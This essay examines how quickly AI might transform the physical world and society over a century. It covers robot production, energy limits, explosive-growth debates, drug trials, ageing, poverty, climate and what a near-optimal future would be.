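The other support comes from biology. Duckweed, a floating pond plant, can double in about two days on sunlight, water and dissolved minerals, so self-copying machinery can be that fast. But the pond already contains the materials duckweed needs, and duckweed doesn't have to make computers or power lines. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, discuss a case for weekly doubling and the natural resource limits that might prevent it.

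A historical argument gives similar numbers. *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* divides the human past into foraging, farming and industry, with doubling times of a quarter of a million years, a thousand years and fifteen years. Growth therefore sped up 250-fold and then 67-fold. Another speed-up in that range would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months, though two past transitions are very little to extrapolate from.

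### The slow start

An industry that can double every year has yet to be built. According to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and most buyers wanted them for research or marketing.

They consider what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. Demand would be almost unlimited. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces labour costing $30 an hour pays for itself in six weeks. But a new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. Reducers, the gears that trade a motor's speed for force, are also in short supply. The world's current supply would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if nobody else used any.

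Denain and Rivière conclude that producing 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million plausible. They compare this with wartime mobilisations, which also took time. The United States, for example, took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing during the Second World War. They deliberately leave out robots that help to build robots, and they assume that ordinary people manage everything.

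Binder's simulation of the transition includes robots, and it is also slow at first. Electricity generation takes about four years to double, then two more to double again. Robot production climbs from near zero to tens of millions within a few years. If production reached 10 million a year and then doubled annually, it would pass a billion a year about seven years later. So even on fairly optimistic assumptions, it would take roughly a decade to go from capable robots to a robot workforce about as large as the human one.

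### Forty-four doublings

People use energy at a rate equal to about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches Earth, so their energy use could grow about 10,000-fold, or a little over 13 doublings, before it matched that sunlight. The Sun emits about two billion times more energy than Earth receives, which allows another 31 doublings, or about 44 in total. Growth beyond that would require travel to other stars.

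To use the Sun's whole energy output within a hundred years, industry would have to double 44 times, or about once every 2.3 years on average, which is growth of 36% a year. The table assumes that energy use grows in proportion to industrial output.

| Growth | Time to use all the sunlight reaching Earth | Time to use the Sun's whole output |
|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 312 years | 1,036 years |
| 10% a year | 97 years | 321 years |
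| 30% a year | 35 years | 117 years |
| Doubling every 2 years | 27 years | 88 years |
| Doubling every year | 13 years | 44 years |

A slow start makes little difference over a century. If the first ten years brought only three doublings, the other 41 would have to take about 2.2 years each instead of 2.3. The starting figures don't matter much either. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses the 0.01% figure in one place, but elsewhere gives numbers that leave room for only a thousandfold increase on Earth, which removes about three doublings.

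Nobody could really use all the sunlight that reaches Earth, because people, farms and forests need some of it. Forethought calculates that a hundredfold increase in energy use would require the sunlight falling on less than 2% of the oceans or deserts. (Ordinary solar panels turn only about a fifth of the light into electricity, so they would have to cover several times that area.)

Waste heat puts a lower cap on some sources of power. Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat, and Earth can shed extra heat only by getting warmer. The heat it radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so, ignoring climate feedbacks, a hundredfold increase in energy use would warm the surface by about 1°C, and a thousandfold increase by about 10°C. Forethought points out that fusion plants producing half as much power as the sunlight falling on Earth would warm it by tens of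 degrees, far more than the worst forecasts of warming from greenhouse gases.

Solar panels on the ground mostly avoid this problem because the sunlight would have heated the ground anyway. Nuclear power and power beamed down from space add extra heat. With yearly doublings, an economy that relied on fusion would warm the Earth by one degree after about seven years and by ten degrees after about ten years. Industry would then have to switch to ground-based solar power or move off the planet. About 31 of the 44 doublings have to happen in space anyway, and none of the doubling times above is based on experience of building there.

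### Knowing how to build and having built

Society could reach technological maturity, which is a state of knowledge, decades before or after industry has built enough to complete the 44 doublings. Engineers could have a complete, tested design for solar collectors around the Sun while industry was still on its twentieth doubling. Construction could also finish first, since Binder's economy keeps doubling without new inventions. Some discoveries, however, need instruments that only a much larger industry can supply.

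Estimates of the time from superintelligence to maturity are mostly given in words rather than numbers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has long argued that a superintelligence would quickly develop the technologies people can already foresee. Forethought is barely more precise, and expects many of the important inventions to take years or decades.

As a rough check, the conservative case of Forethought's research equation gives 436 years' worth of ordinary progress in the hundred years after AI matches human research effort. In the aggressive case, research effort grows 25-fold a year for a decade, a hundred-trillion-fold in all. That gives about 660 years' worth of progress in the decade and, if effort then stays constant, about 840 over the whole century.

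Industrial growth would add to this because a larger industry can make more chips. Suppose research effort keeps growing in step with energy use after the first decade of the conservative case, and industry's energy use reaches the Sun's whole output at the end of the century. The total would then rise from 436 to about 1,100 years' worth.

Nobody knows how many years' worth of ordinary progress maturity requires. All of these cases get there in time if it requires 400, and none do if it requires 5,000. The 5,000 figure may be too high, because in the equation even a thousand years' worth of progress would make technology about 270,000 times as productive, and physics may not allow that much. The equation also accounts for extra researchers but not cleverer ones, so it may underestimate how much superintelligence would speed up progress. Maturity within a century of superintelligence therefore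 seems plausible if it requires no more than about a thousand years' worth of ordinary progress.

### The dispute over explosive growth

Economists usually measure growth by GDP, and many expect AI to add little to it. Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed the arguments over "explosive growth", which they define as world output rising more than 30% above its previous peak in a single year.

Their main argument for it relies on AI turning labour into something people can manufacture. Suppose that, with technology held constant, doubling everything people can manufacture, including AI workers, multiplies output by 2^d. Growth then accelerates if λ/β + d is greater than 1, where λ again measures how much extra researchers help and β measures how much harder ideas become to find. They take λ/β to be about 0.32 for the US economy, so d has to be above 0.68. If a second copy of all the factories and workers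 would produce as much as the first, d is 1, which is well above that threshold, and growth accelerates.

They also show that growth could be explosive without any new technology if an AI worker cost less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where *s* is the share of output that society saves and invests. They put the cost at about $15,000, based on an estimate of how much computation a human brain does. At that cost, a savings rate of 20% is enough. But if the brain does ten times as much computation, which is within the range of expert estimates, the cost is $150,000 and society would have to save everything it produced. If chip prices kept halving every two and a half years, that cost would fall to $15,000 in a little over eight years.

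Erdil and Besiroglu judge explosive growth this century "about as likely as not", given AI that can do nearly all human work. That may seem low, since they rate each of nine objections as unlikely or very unlikely to succeed. But small risks add up. With an illustrative 10% for each of the five unlikely objections and 3% for each of the four very unlikely ones, the chance that all nine fail is 52% if they are independent. (They think the objections are correlated, which would raise it.)

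Epoch AI put similar ideas into a simulation, *GATE* (2025). An imaginary planner divides world output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips and AI research. More computing power automates more tasks, which raises output and pays for more computing power. The planner faces extra costs for expanding too fast, and users can add limits such as scarce land. With the default settings, world output grows by 23% in 2027, a forecast met with disbelief in the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*.

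Under the default settings, the planner also invests heavily very early. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that the model's optimal AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, 50 times the $500 billion planned for OpenAI's Stargate project. Actual investment was nowhere near that, so the 2027 forecast no longer has a basis. The planner invests so much because it knows that AI will take over work for which people now earn about $50 trillion a year, whereas real investors have to guess. Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* acknowledges that the model also overstates growth by letting AI replace physical workers without any robots, and understates it by leaving out progress in every technology except AI.

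Conventional forecasts of how much AI will add to growth are at least fifty times lower than Epoch AI's. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) lists an OECD estimate that AI will add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, a European Central Bank estimate of 0.29, and an Epoch AI estimate of 30. RAND, a research organisation, has an intermediate estimate. It found that annual growth would be 3.8 percentage points higher on average if AI could replace people completely than if it only assisted them. RAND treats that as an upper bound because the estimate depends on AI being safe and people deploying it successfully.

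Small differences in annual growth lead to large differences in output over a century. At 3% a year, world output would grow 19-fold in a hundred years. At the OECD's higher rate it would grow 34-fold, and at RAND's average rate about 720-fold. All three are below the 10,000-fold limit set by Earth's sunlight.

People disagree partly about what AI will be able to do and partly about what to measure. If robots made goods almost free while haircuts and childcare still needed people, GDP might grow modestly while the number of factories doubled every year. This is why Binder doesn't convert his results into GDP. Growth also doesn't have to be explosive to matter for the hundred-year question. At 12% a year, which is below any definition of explosive growth, output would multiply 10,000-fold in about 80 years.

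### What might hold industry back

Land and energy are the obvious physical limits. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that land leaves room for close to a hundredfold increase, because cities and other built-up areas cover only about 1.5 million of Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. They say a hundredfold increase would permit explosive growth if it took 20 years or less. But over 20 years it works out to 26% a year, and reaching the usual threshold of 30% would require about 17 and a half years. They also allow for limits that nobody has thought of. Growth has become about 30 times faster since farming began, and they count one new bottleneck in that time, slower population growth. From this they estimate a 40% chance of another before growth becomes ten times faster, then lower that estimate because the specific candidates look weak.

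Mineral depletion is a reason to expect industrial growth to slow, though not to stop. Mining makes up only about 1% of output in Binder's tables, so even a large rise in its costs would hardly slow the rest of industry, and he expects only oil to run short. But a deposit that would last 500 years at today's rate of extraction would last five years at a hundred times that rate, and much less if production kept doubling. Industry would need to use poorer ores or substitute common metals for scarce ones, probably well before it reached Earth's energy limit.

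Governments might forbid such rapid industrial growth. Binder replies that the factories would move to whichever country allowed them, and that country would soon be much richer and better armed than its neighbours. Erdil and Besiroglu note that from the 1780s to the 1840s, England banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers took machines, blueprints and workers abroad anyway. On the other hand, regulation has held back nuclear energy in many countries for decades. A delay would matter less than a permanent ban. If industry could double every year, society could wait 56 years before starting and still use the Sun's whole output within 100 years.

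Investment takes time even when everyone wants it, and a factory that takes two years to build can't help output double in one. Erdil and Besiroglu note that China has sustained growth of about 10% a year and briefly reached about 15%, so the threshold for explosive growth is only twice that peak, and AI would be helping. Binder's slower figure, well under two years per doubling, already includes construction delays. But it applies only once robots can do almost all the physical work, and whether they will be able to is the larger uncertainty.

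The remaining objection is that people might not want so much. Erdil and Besiroglu answer that even if people insisted on human workers for 5–10% of tasks, output could still grow 1,000- to 10,000-fold. Binder expects rivalry between countries and companies to keep them reinvesting. Neither reply explains why ordinary people would want 44 doublings. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Tenfold growth takes between three and four doublings, which a self-running industry could manage in less than a decade. At an ordinary 3% a year, output would grow tenfold in 78 years and 19-fold in a hundred, so a century might be enough to reach that living standard even without an industrial explosion.

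## How soon particular problems could be solved

A world with ten times today's output could still have cancer, slums and a warming climate. Some problems mainly require a new idea, while others can't be solved until an experiment finishes, a power plant is built or a parliament votes.

| Problem | What "solved" would mean | Thinking | Physical work | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | hardly anyone dies early or suffers for long from an illness | finding causes, designing treatments | experiments, trials, manufacture | approval rules, who pays |
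| Ageing | the risk of death stops climbing steeply with age | as for disease, plus finding a reliable measure of ageing | waiting for people to grow old | whether regulators approve drugs for ageing itself |
| Poverty | nobody lives below a decent minimum, or poor countries catch up with rich ones | better policy and logistics | roads, power, clinics | corruption, redistribution, trade |
| Climate | net emissions reach zero and warming stops | cheaper clean technology | replacing power plants, vehicles and furnaces | permits, prices, treaties |

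AI would speed up the thinking most. Mathematics gives some idea of what happens when a problem consists of almost nothing else.

### A problem made of thought

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems with a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is to determine whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, about 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours and found a smooth flow that breaks down this way. That is 880,000 hours of work, or 440 years for someone who works 2,000 hours a year. Another model then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer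 can check every step.

NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that two weeks later, mathematicians believed the proof was correct but had learned little from its 166 pages. One of them thought the proof could help the field after "some serious re-writing". The 722 manuscripts OpenAI released in October present the same difficulty on a larger scale. Even after a computer checks a proof, somebody has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question.

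The announcement may also exaggerate how much time AI saved. Mathematicians already expected Navier–Stokes to be the next of the seven problems to be solved, so AI may have brought the answer forward by years rather than decades. Even so, solving it in 88 hours is extremely fast, and no drug trial could finish in that time.

### The compressed century

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and used to be a biologist, made the best-known forecast for medicine in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He predicts a "compressed 21st century", in which powerful AI will achieve in 5 to 10 years the biological progress that would otherwise take 50 to 100. He counts the 5 to 10 years from when AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and runs as millions of copies, each 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

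He estimates that about one major discovery a year, such as gene editing or a new kind of microscope, drives more than half of progress in biology. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. He argues that many could have come earlier. Biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. Many of the discoveries also began as small projects that few people believed in, so a lack of money wasn't the main obstacle. Most don't depend on one another, so a large number of AIs could pursue them at once.

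Amodei lists five things that limit what intelligence can do: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too complex or chaotic to predict, human constraints such as laws and habits, and the laws of physics. He expects AI to find ways around some of them over time. He is open to a thousand years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of a hundred years of progress in one year. The average speed is about the same in both cases, so the difference must come from delays that take up most of a single year but only a small part of a decade.

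The weakest step in his argument is the claim that everything else in medicine "mostly follows" from the major discoveries. If those discoveries drive half of all progress, and AI makes them ten times more frequent while the other half continues at its old pace, overall progress is only 5.5 times faster. Ten years would then bring 55 years of progress, at the bottom of his range, and five years would bring 27.

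He thinks cancer cases and deaths could both fall by 95% or more. He notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. At that rate, they would be 87% lower after a century and 95% lower after about 150 years, without any help from AI. At ten times that pace, the 95% reduction would take about 15 years. However, part of the past decline came from people giving up smoking, a gain that can't be repeated. He also expects that nearly all natural infectious diseases will become preventable or treatable, and that Alzheimer's will become preventable, though the damage it has already done may not be reversible.

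Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made a bolder claim on the American television programme *60 Minutes* in April 2025. Asked about the end of disease, he said it was within reach: "Maybe within the next decade or so, I don't see why not." He hedged the claim with "maybe" and gave much less argument for it than Amodei gave for his.

Amodei hasn't retreated from his forecast. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he guessed that clinical trials would take one year once AI designed better drugs. But his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) turns from the benefits of AI to its risks, and his *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) treats political institutions as an obstacle, comparing their slowness to that of Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree.

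### One drug from idea to patient

Rentosertib is the clearest test so far of how AI affects the time it takes to develop a drug. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within two to four years of diagnosis. The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein the drug blocks and to design the molecule.

A new drug usually goes through three phases of human trials. Phase 1 tests safety in a small group, often of healthy volunteers; phase 2 looks for signs of benefit in patients; and phase 3 tests the benefit in a larger group. The trade association BIO and its partners calculated the average length of each phase in *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020* (2021). Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF* gives the industry's usual time for an earlier stage, from starting a project to choosing a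 candidate molecule.

| Step | Typical time | Rentosertib |
|---|---|---|
| Idea to candidate molecule | 2.5 to 4 years | 1.5 years |
| Phase 1 | 2.3 years | about 5 years for phases 1 and 2, including preparation and waiting |
| Phase 2 | 3.6 years | (included above) |
| Phase 3 | 3.3 years | 3.4 years planned |
| Application and approval | 1.3 years | 0.75 years planned |
| Total | 13 to 14.5 years | about 10.7 years |

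Insilico found the target for its drug rentosertib at the end of 2019, launched phase 3 in July 2026, and hopes for approval in September 2030 (Proffitt 2026, *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*). *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that getting from target to drug candidate took 18 months. Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, says that after this point "you're moving with the speed of traffic".

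Even if discovery were instant, a typical drug would still need 10.5 years and rentosertib about nine. A typical drug that AI designed on its first day would therefore not be ready within Amodei's decade unless trials also became faster. But a century is long enough for nine typical rounds of trials in a row, each designed using the results of the one before.

AI could also put many more drugs into trials at once. BIO found that 7.9% of drugs entering phase 1 reach approval. If AI supplied a thousand candidates for phase 1 that were no better than today's, about 79 would be approved ten years later, provided there were enough patients and clinics to test them.

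Nobody yet knows whether drugs designed by AI will fail less often. In rentosertib's phase 2a trial, 71 patients at 22 sites in China took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety, and side effects were about as common with the drug as with the placebo, although *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* mentions rare cases of liver damage. The trial also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. Insilico Medicine (2026) reports that it rose by 98.4 millilitres on average at the highest once-daily dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres on the placebo.

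Those averages come from fewer than twenty patients per group. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* gives 95% confidence intervals of 10.9 to 185.9 millilitres for that dose and −116.1 to 75.6 for the placebo. A rough calculation from these puts the difference between the drug and the placebo at −11 to 248 millilitres, so chance could explain the result. It was promising enough to justify phase 3, but it doesn't show that the drug works.

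### What could make trials shorter

Patients take a drug for only a small part of its development time. Rentosertib's phase 2a treatment lasted 12 weeks and its phase 3 treatment will last 52, a total of 64 weeks out of about nine years. The rest goes to earlier safety tests, preparation, fundraising, paperwork and finding patients. After the phase 2a results, Drug Discovery News' *Machine learning drives progress in fibrosis treatment* reported that phase 3 would begin in 2025, but the start was delayed to 2026.

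Recruitment is the largest delay in phase 3. Insilico needs 320 patients from about 50 sites and expects to enrol the last of them in November 2028, 28 months after the launch. At that rate, each site would enrol one patient every four or five months on average. If all 320 started within the first month, the results would arrive after about 14 months instead of 41.

More effective drugs need smaller trials. The number of patients needed to detect an effect falls with the square of its size, so if a drug worked twice as well as Insilico hopes its own will, a trial could enroll 80 patients instead of 320, which would take seven months at the same rate of recruitment. Amodei relies on this point when he blames much of the slowness of trials on drugs that barely work. But small trials miss rare harms. If 40 people take a drug and none has a particular side effect, the true rate of that side effect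 could still be about 7%.

Treatments for some diseases can also be tested quickly. Takeda's psoriasis pill zasocitinib showed its benefit in 16 weeks. In two phase 3 trials, 61.3% and 51.9% of patients taking it improved by at least 90%, compared with 5% and 4% of those on the placebo (Fierce Biotech, *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data*, 2026).

When the outcome that matters takes a long time to appear, researchers can use a surrogate, a measurement that changes sooner and should predict it. Rentosertib's phase 3 trial will measure the yearly decline in lung capacity, according to Respiratory Therapy, so researchers don't have to wait to see which patients live longer. Companies can also overlap or skip phases. Insilico went from phase 2a to phase 3 in China without a phase 2b trial, according to Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF*. Covid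 vaccines reached approval in nine months, and Amodei thinks two would have been enough. But governments paid for much of that work in advance, and because the virus spread fast, researchers could soon see who was protected.

Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* objects that a lack of intelligence is rarely the biggest barrier to progress. It compares trials to housing in London, where builders have known how to build homes for centuries but rules stop them. The objection seems right about regulatory permission, but it is weaker for patient recruitment, because AI could search medical records and handle much of the paperwork. If regulators cooperate, one-year trials look achievable for drugs with large, quick effects. For other drugs, trials that short would require surrogate endpoints that doctors can trust.

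### Ageing

Amodei suggests that the compressed century could double the human lifespan to 150. Life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to 75, so he calls another doubling "on trend". He acknowledges that the earlier gain came mostly from preventing childhood deaths, and that the next one would have to come from slowing ageing. His evidence that this is possible includes drugs that lengthen rats' maximum lifespan by 25–50% and turtles that live for 200 years.

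Curing diseases one by one wouldn't bring lifespans close to 150 years. From about the age of thirty, a person's risk of dying within the next year doubles roughly every eight years, so halving the risk at every age adds only about eight years of life. If cancer causes a quarter of deaths, eliminating it adds a little over three years. Adding 75 years this way would require cutting the risk of death at every age more than 600-fold. A treatment that slowed the doubling could add far more years, but nobody has shown that any drug does this in people.

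Testing such a drug takes a long time if researchers wait for deaths. If the drug cuts the death rate by a fifth, a trial needs about 630 deaths to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, by the standard formula. With 5,000 participants aged 80, about 5.5% of whom would normally die in the first year, that takes about two and a half years. With 5,000 participants aged 50, it takes about 17 years. The trial in older people is a sensible first step, but it can't show what happens to someone who takes the drug for fifty years, and some treatments may work only if people start young.

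A surrogate measure of ageing would shorten the wait, and Amodei thinks a reliable one may be the most important thing missing. Existing candidates include "ageing clocks", which estimate a person's biological age from chemical marks on DNA or from proteins in the blood. But a measure can predict death without causing it, so a drug that improves the measure may not help the patient and may even do harm. The heart drug torcetrapib raised "good" cholesterol by 72%, which doctors expected to save lives. In a trial of about 15,000 people that ended in 2006, 93 patients who took the drug died, compared with 59 of those who didn't take it.

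A treatment might change a biological ageing clock without delaying death. To rule that out, researchers need at least one treatment that both changes the clock and delays death. The first long trial has to measure deaths directly, because it is meant to test whether the clock can be used instead. After that, later drugs of the same kind could be tested much faster.

Zhavoronkov hopes rentosertib will lead to treatments for ageing, and describes lung fibrosis as a "gateway" to it. Insilico found that blocking the protein rentosertib blocks reduced some signs of ageing in cells, but the company accepts that this doesn't make rentosertib an anti-ageing therapy.

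Some people expect success much sooner. Ray Kurzweil thinks the most health-conscious people could reach "longevity escape velocity", the point at which medicine adds at least a year of life expectancy every year, in the early 2030s. Amodei thinks a lifespan of 150 might give most people alive today enough time to reach it, but adds that such a lifespan may not be biologically possible. Nobody could soon confirm that a treatment lets people live to 150. A century is long enough to develop treatments for ageing, but a fifty-year-old who began a perfect one today would not turn 150 until 2126.

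### From invention to use

Even approved treatments and finished inventions have no effect until people use them. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between developing AI methods, building useful applications and getting people to adopt them. New methods can arrive every few months. Applications take longer because developers have to make them reliable in a particular setting. Adoption is slower still because people have to learn new habits and organisations have to change their rules and divide up work differently. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades.

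Their historical example is electricity. Factory owners who swapped a steam engine for an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came about forty years after electric power became available, when owners rebuilt their factories around many small motors and retrained their workers.

One reply is that AI, unlike a motor, could do much of the adapting. It could read a company's files, learn its procedures and fit in without anyone rebuilding the office. Patel's February interview with Amodei included a segment called "Is diffusion cope?", which raised the possibility that slow adoption might just be an excuse for AI that can't yet do the job. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* answers that installing an AI coding tool is already easy and that the hard part is persuading people to try it. The essay adds that if people would keep finding new uses for today's models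 for years, even if nobody ever made a better one, then adoption does lag behind capability.

Amodei replies that medicine is unusual. Developing a drug is cumbersome, but doctors and patients generally use drugs that work. He contrasts drugs with nuclear power, which needs a collective political decision. So Narayanan and Kapoor's argument probably applies less to a cancer pill than to a new electricity grid.

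Slow adoption is a strong objection to forecasts that the world will be transformed within ten years. It is a much weaker objection to forecasts for the next hundred years, since even electrification took only a few decades. It still applies over a century to remedies that people leave unused for generations.

### Poverty

Edward Jenner introduced a smallpox vaccine in 1796. The World Health Organization began its intensive campaign to wipe out the disease in 1967, and the last natural case came ten years later. Better needles and a vaccine that could survive hot weather helped the campaign. For most of the 181 years between the vaccine and the end of the disease, people knew how to prevent smallpox but didn't do so everywhere.

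Giving poor people money is an equally well-known partial remedy for extreme poverty. Around 800 million people live on less than $3 a day, the World Bank's threshold for extreme poverty. If they had no income, raising them all to that line would cost about $900 billion a year, roughly half a percent of world output measured at the same prices. They do have some income, so the real shortfall is smaller. Finding the right people and getting money to them in war zones is hard, but the world could afford to do it now. It hasn't happened mostly because rich countries have not decided to pay and some poor countries' governments have not decided to let the money through.

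AI could help with some of this, for example by planning deliveries or finding cheaper ways to fight malaria. Amodei thinks perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. He is less confident about their economies, because of corruption, weak institutions and people who refuse help they distrust.

Catching up with rich countries is a more ambitious aim than ending extreme poverty. Amodei puts output per person at about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. His "dream scenario" is growth of 20% a year in the developing world, half from better economic decisions made with AI's advice and half from new technology. The table shows how long sub-Saharan Africa would need to reach China's current level of about $13,000 and the current US level.

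| Growth per person | To $13,000 | To $75,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 188 years | 364 years |
| 3% a year | 63 years | 123 years |
| 5% a year | 38 years | 74 years |
| 10% a year | 20 years | 38 years |
| 20% a year | 10 years | 20 years |

In Amodei's dream scenario, developing economies grow by 20% a year, which he expects would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current GDP per person in 5 to 10 years. That estimate is slightly too short. The region's population grows by about 2.5% a year, so 20% total growth is only about 17% per person, and catching up would take twelve years. To reach today's American level within a century, the region would need annual growth of just 3.7% per person.

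Several East Asian economies grew by about 10% a year for decades, so 3.7% is possible. But it is well above the roughly 1% that sub-Saharan Africa has achieved recently, and AI could prevent poor countries from growing the way East Asia did. Those East Asian countries grew rich partly by exporting goods made with cheap labour, which would be worth little if robots could do the same work. Poor countries would then depend more on owning robots, or on transfers from people who do.

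### Clean energy and climate

AI research helps with climate change mostly by making clean technology cheap enough that governments and companies can choose it without sacrificing anything. Amodei expects AI to make cutting emissions far less costly and disruptive through better clean energy, carbon removal and lab-grown meat, but he gives no date. The available dates are political targets rather than forecasts. The European Union aims for net-zero emissions by 2050, China by 2060 and India by 2070.

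Construction can be fast when a government wants it. After the 1973 oil crisis, France used existing designs to raise the nuclear share of its electricity from less than a tenth to about three quarters in roughly fifteen years. Other countries had access to the same technology but mostly didn't follow. Electricity is also only about a fifth of the energy people use. Ships, steelworks and home heating have to change too, and their owners will want to keep equipment that still works.

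Reaching net zero would roughly stop further warming but wouldn't undo it. To lower carbon dioxide in the air from about 425 parts per million to 350, people would have to remove something like a trillion tonnes, because the oceans and land would release some of what they have absorbed. That is 25 years of emissions at today's rate.

Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air now use around 2,000 kilowatt-hours per tonne. At that rate, removing a trillion tonnes would take about twelve times as much energy as the world now uses in a year. If the energy supply only doubled, removing that much over fifty years would use about 12% of the supply each year. If an industrial explosion made the supply a hundred times larger, the removal could be done in ten years with a little over 1% of the supply each year, as long as the extra energy came mostly from sunlight and didn't create a waste heat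 problem.

Most people benefit from carbon removal whether or not their country pays for it, so each country has a reason to leave the cost to others. AI can lower that cost, but governments would still have to agree on how to split it and how cool they want the planet to be.

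## What would count as near-optimal

Suppose technology and politics both go well, so that industry grows tenfold, most diseases become treatable and nobody is poor. Society would then be well on the way to the common-sense utopia described earlier, in which a hundred billion people live freely and happily on a restored Earth. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that even that utopia would be close to the best that people could achieve. They argue that a society everybody likes could still have a flaw that removes most of its value. They also argue that few futures come close to the best on most plausible ways of valuing them.

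Both arguments concern what would happen if people tried no harder than they do today to bring about the best outcomes. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view "fussy" if very few surviving futures, say under 1%, would then be mostly-great by its standards, and "easygoing" if many would.

### Flaws that people might not notice

A society could have the wrong number of people without anybody noticing. Suppose its resources can support either 100 billion people with 100 units of wellbeing each, or 10 trillion people with 2 units each. On the total view, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, the larger population is twice as good, with 20 trillion units rather than 10 trillion. On a critical-level view, the value of a life is its wellbeing minus some critical level. If that level is 5, the smaller population is worth 9.5 trillion and the larger one minus 30 trillion. Whichever view is right,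 the people in the smaller population would have no complaint, because adding more people wouldn't make them happier.

Society could wrong digital minds by letting people own them or by switching them off, which may be a kind of death. It could also give them too many rights. If a billion digital citizens got the vote alongside a hundred billion humans, and the digital population doubled every year, digital voters would outnumber the humans within seven years. Anyone who thinks distinctively human values matter might regard the future that followed as almost worthless.

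People could also be wrong about what makes a life go well. Hedonists think it is conscious experience, objective-list theorists add goods such as knowledge and friendship, and others think it is getting what one wants. Today these theories mostly have the same practical implications, since money, health and education improve lives according to all of them. Their implications would differ much more once people could design new minds. For example, a hedonist might think a galaxy of blissful machines that know nothing and love nobody is nearly ideal, while an objective-list theorist might see almost no value in it.

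Space raises a similar problem. If settlers can keep whatever they reach first, a few may end up owning almost everything. If everyone alive gets an equal share, much of it may go to people who waste it. Some environmentalists would prefer to leave most of the cosmos untouched, which other people would see as a huge waste. Moorhouse and MacAskill think explosive industrial growth could force people to decide what to do with space within years or decades.

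The list also includes banning the most valuable experiences as unnatural and caring too little about later generations. Even mild impatience can do enormous damage. To gain one unit next year, people who care 2% less about each successive year would accept losing half a unit every year, forever, starting 170 years from now.

History gives some reason to take hidden flaws seriously. Most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies that practised slavery, subjugated women or punished people with great cruelty, and many of them, sometimes including the victims, saw nothing wrong. On many moral views, today's world is also seriously flawed, though for different reasons. Animal advocates point to the tens of billions of farmed animals living in misery each year, opponents of abortion to over 70 million abortions a year, and socialists to extreme inequality.

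However, the list doesn't show that common-sense utopia is seriously flawed. The supposed flaws depend on conflicting moral views, which can't all be right. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they aren't taking sides, only pointing out that often no option is safe on every reasonable view. This is a good reason to doubt any particular blueprint. But a near-best future only has to satisfy the correct moral view, and that might be easy to do.

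The obvious candidate for an undemanding standard is "easygoing liberalism", on which people living the lives they want is most of what matters. An easygoing liberal can ignore the argument about population size, but would find it harder to ignore digital minds, because if those minds are people, their freedom counts too. A reader's comment published with *How hard to achieve is eutopia*, a summary of the argument, shows how an easygoing view can become demanding. The reader suggests that humans want, roughly, for all sentient beings to do as they like, and a few sentences later describes a universe packed with computers, with each mind living in its own fantasy world. By that standard, a hundred billion happy people on Earth would fall far short of near-optimal.

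### Multiplying the factors

Moorhouse and MacAskill use a simple model to explain how one flaw could ruin an otherwise excellent future. Each important feature of the future, such as happiness, freedom or diversity, gets a score between 0 and 1, and the value of the future is the scores multiplied together. Scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 have an average of 0.78 but a product of only 0.02. Similarly, someone with good friends, good health and plenty of money may still have a bad life because of severe depression.

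Small flaws also compound. Ten factors at 0.9 each have a product of 0.9^10, or about 0.35. For the product to reach 0.9, each factor has to be about 0.99.

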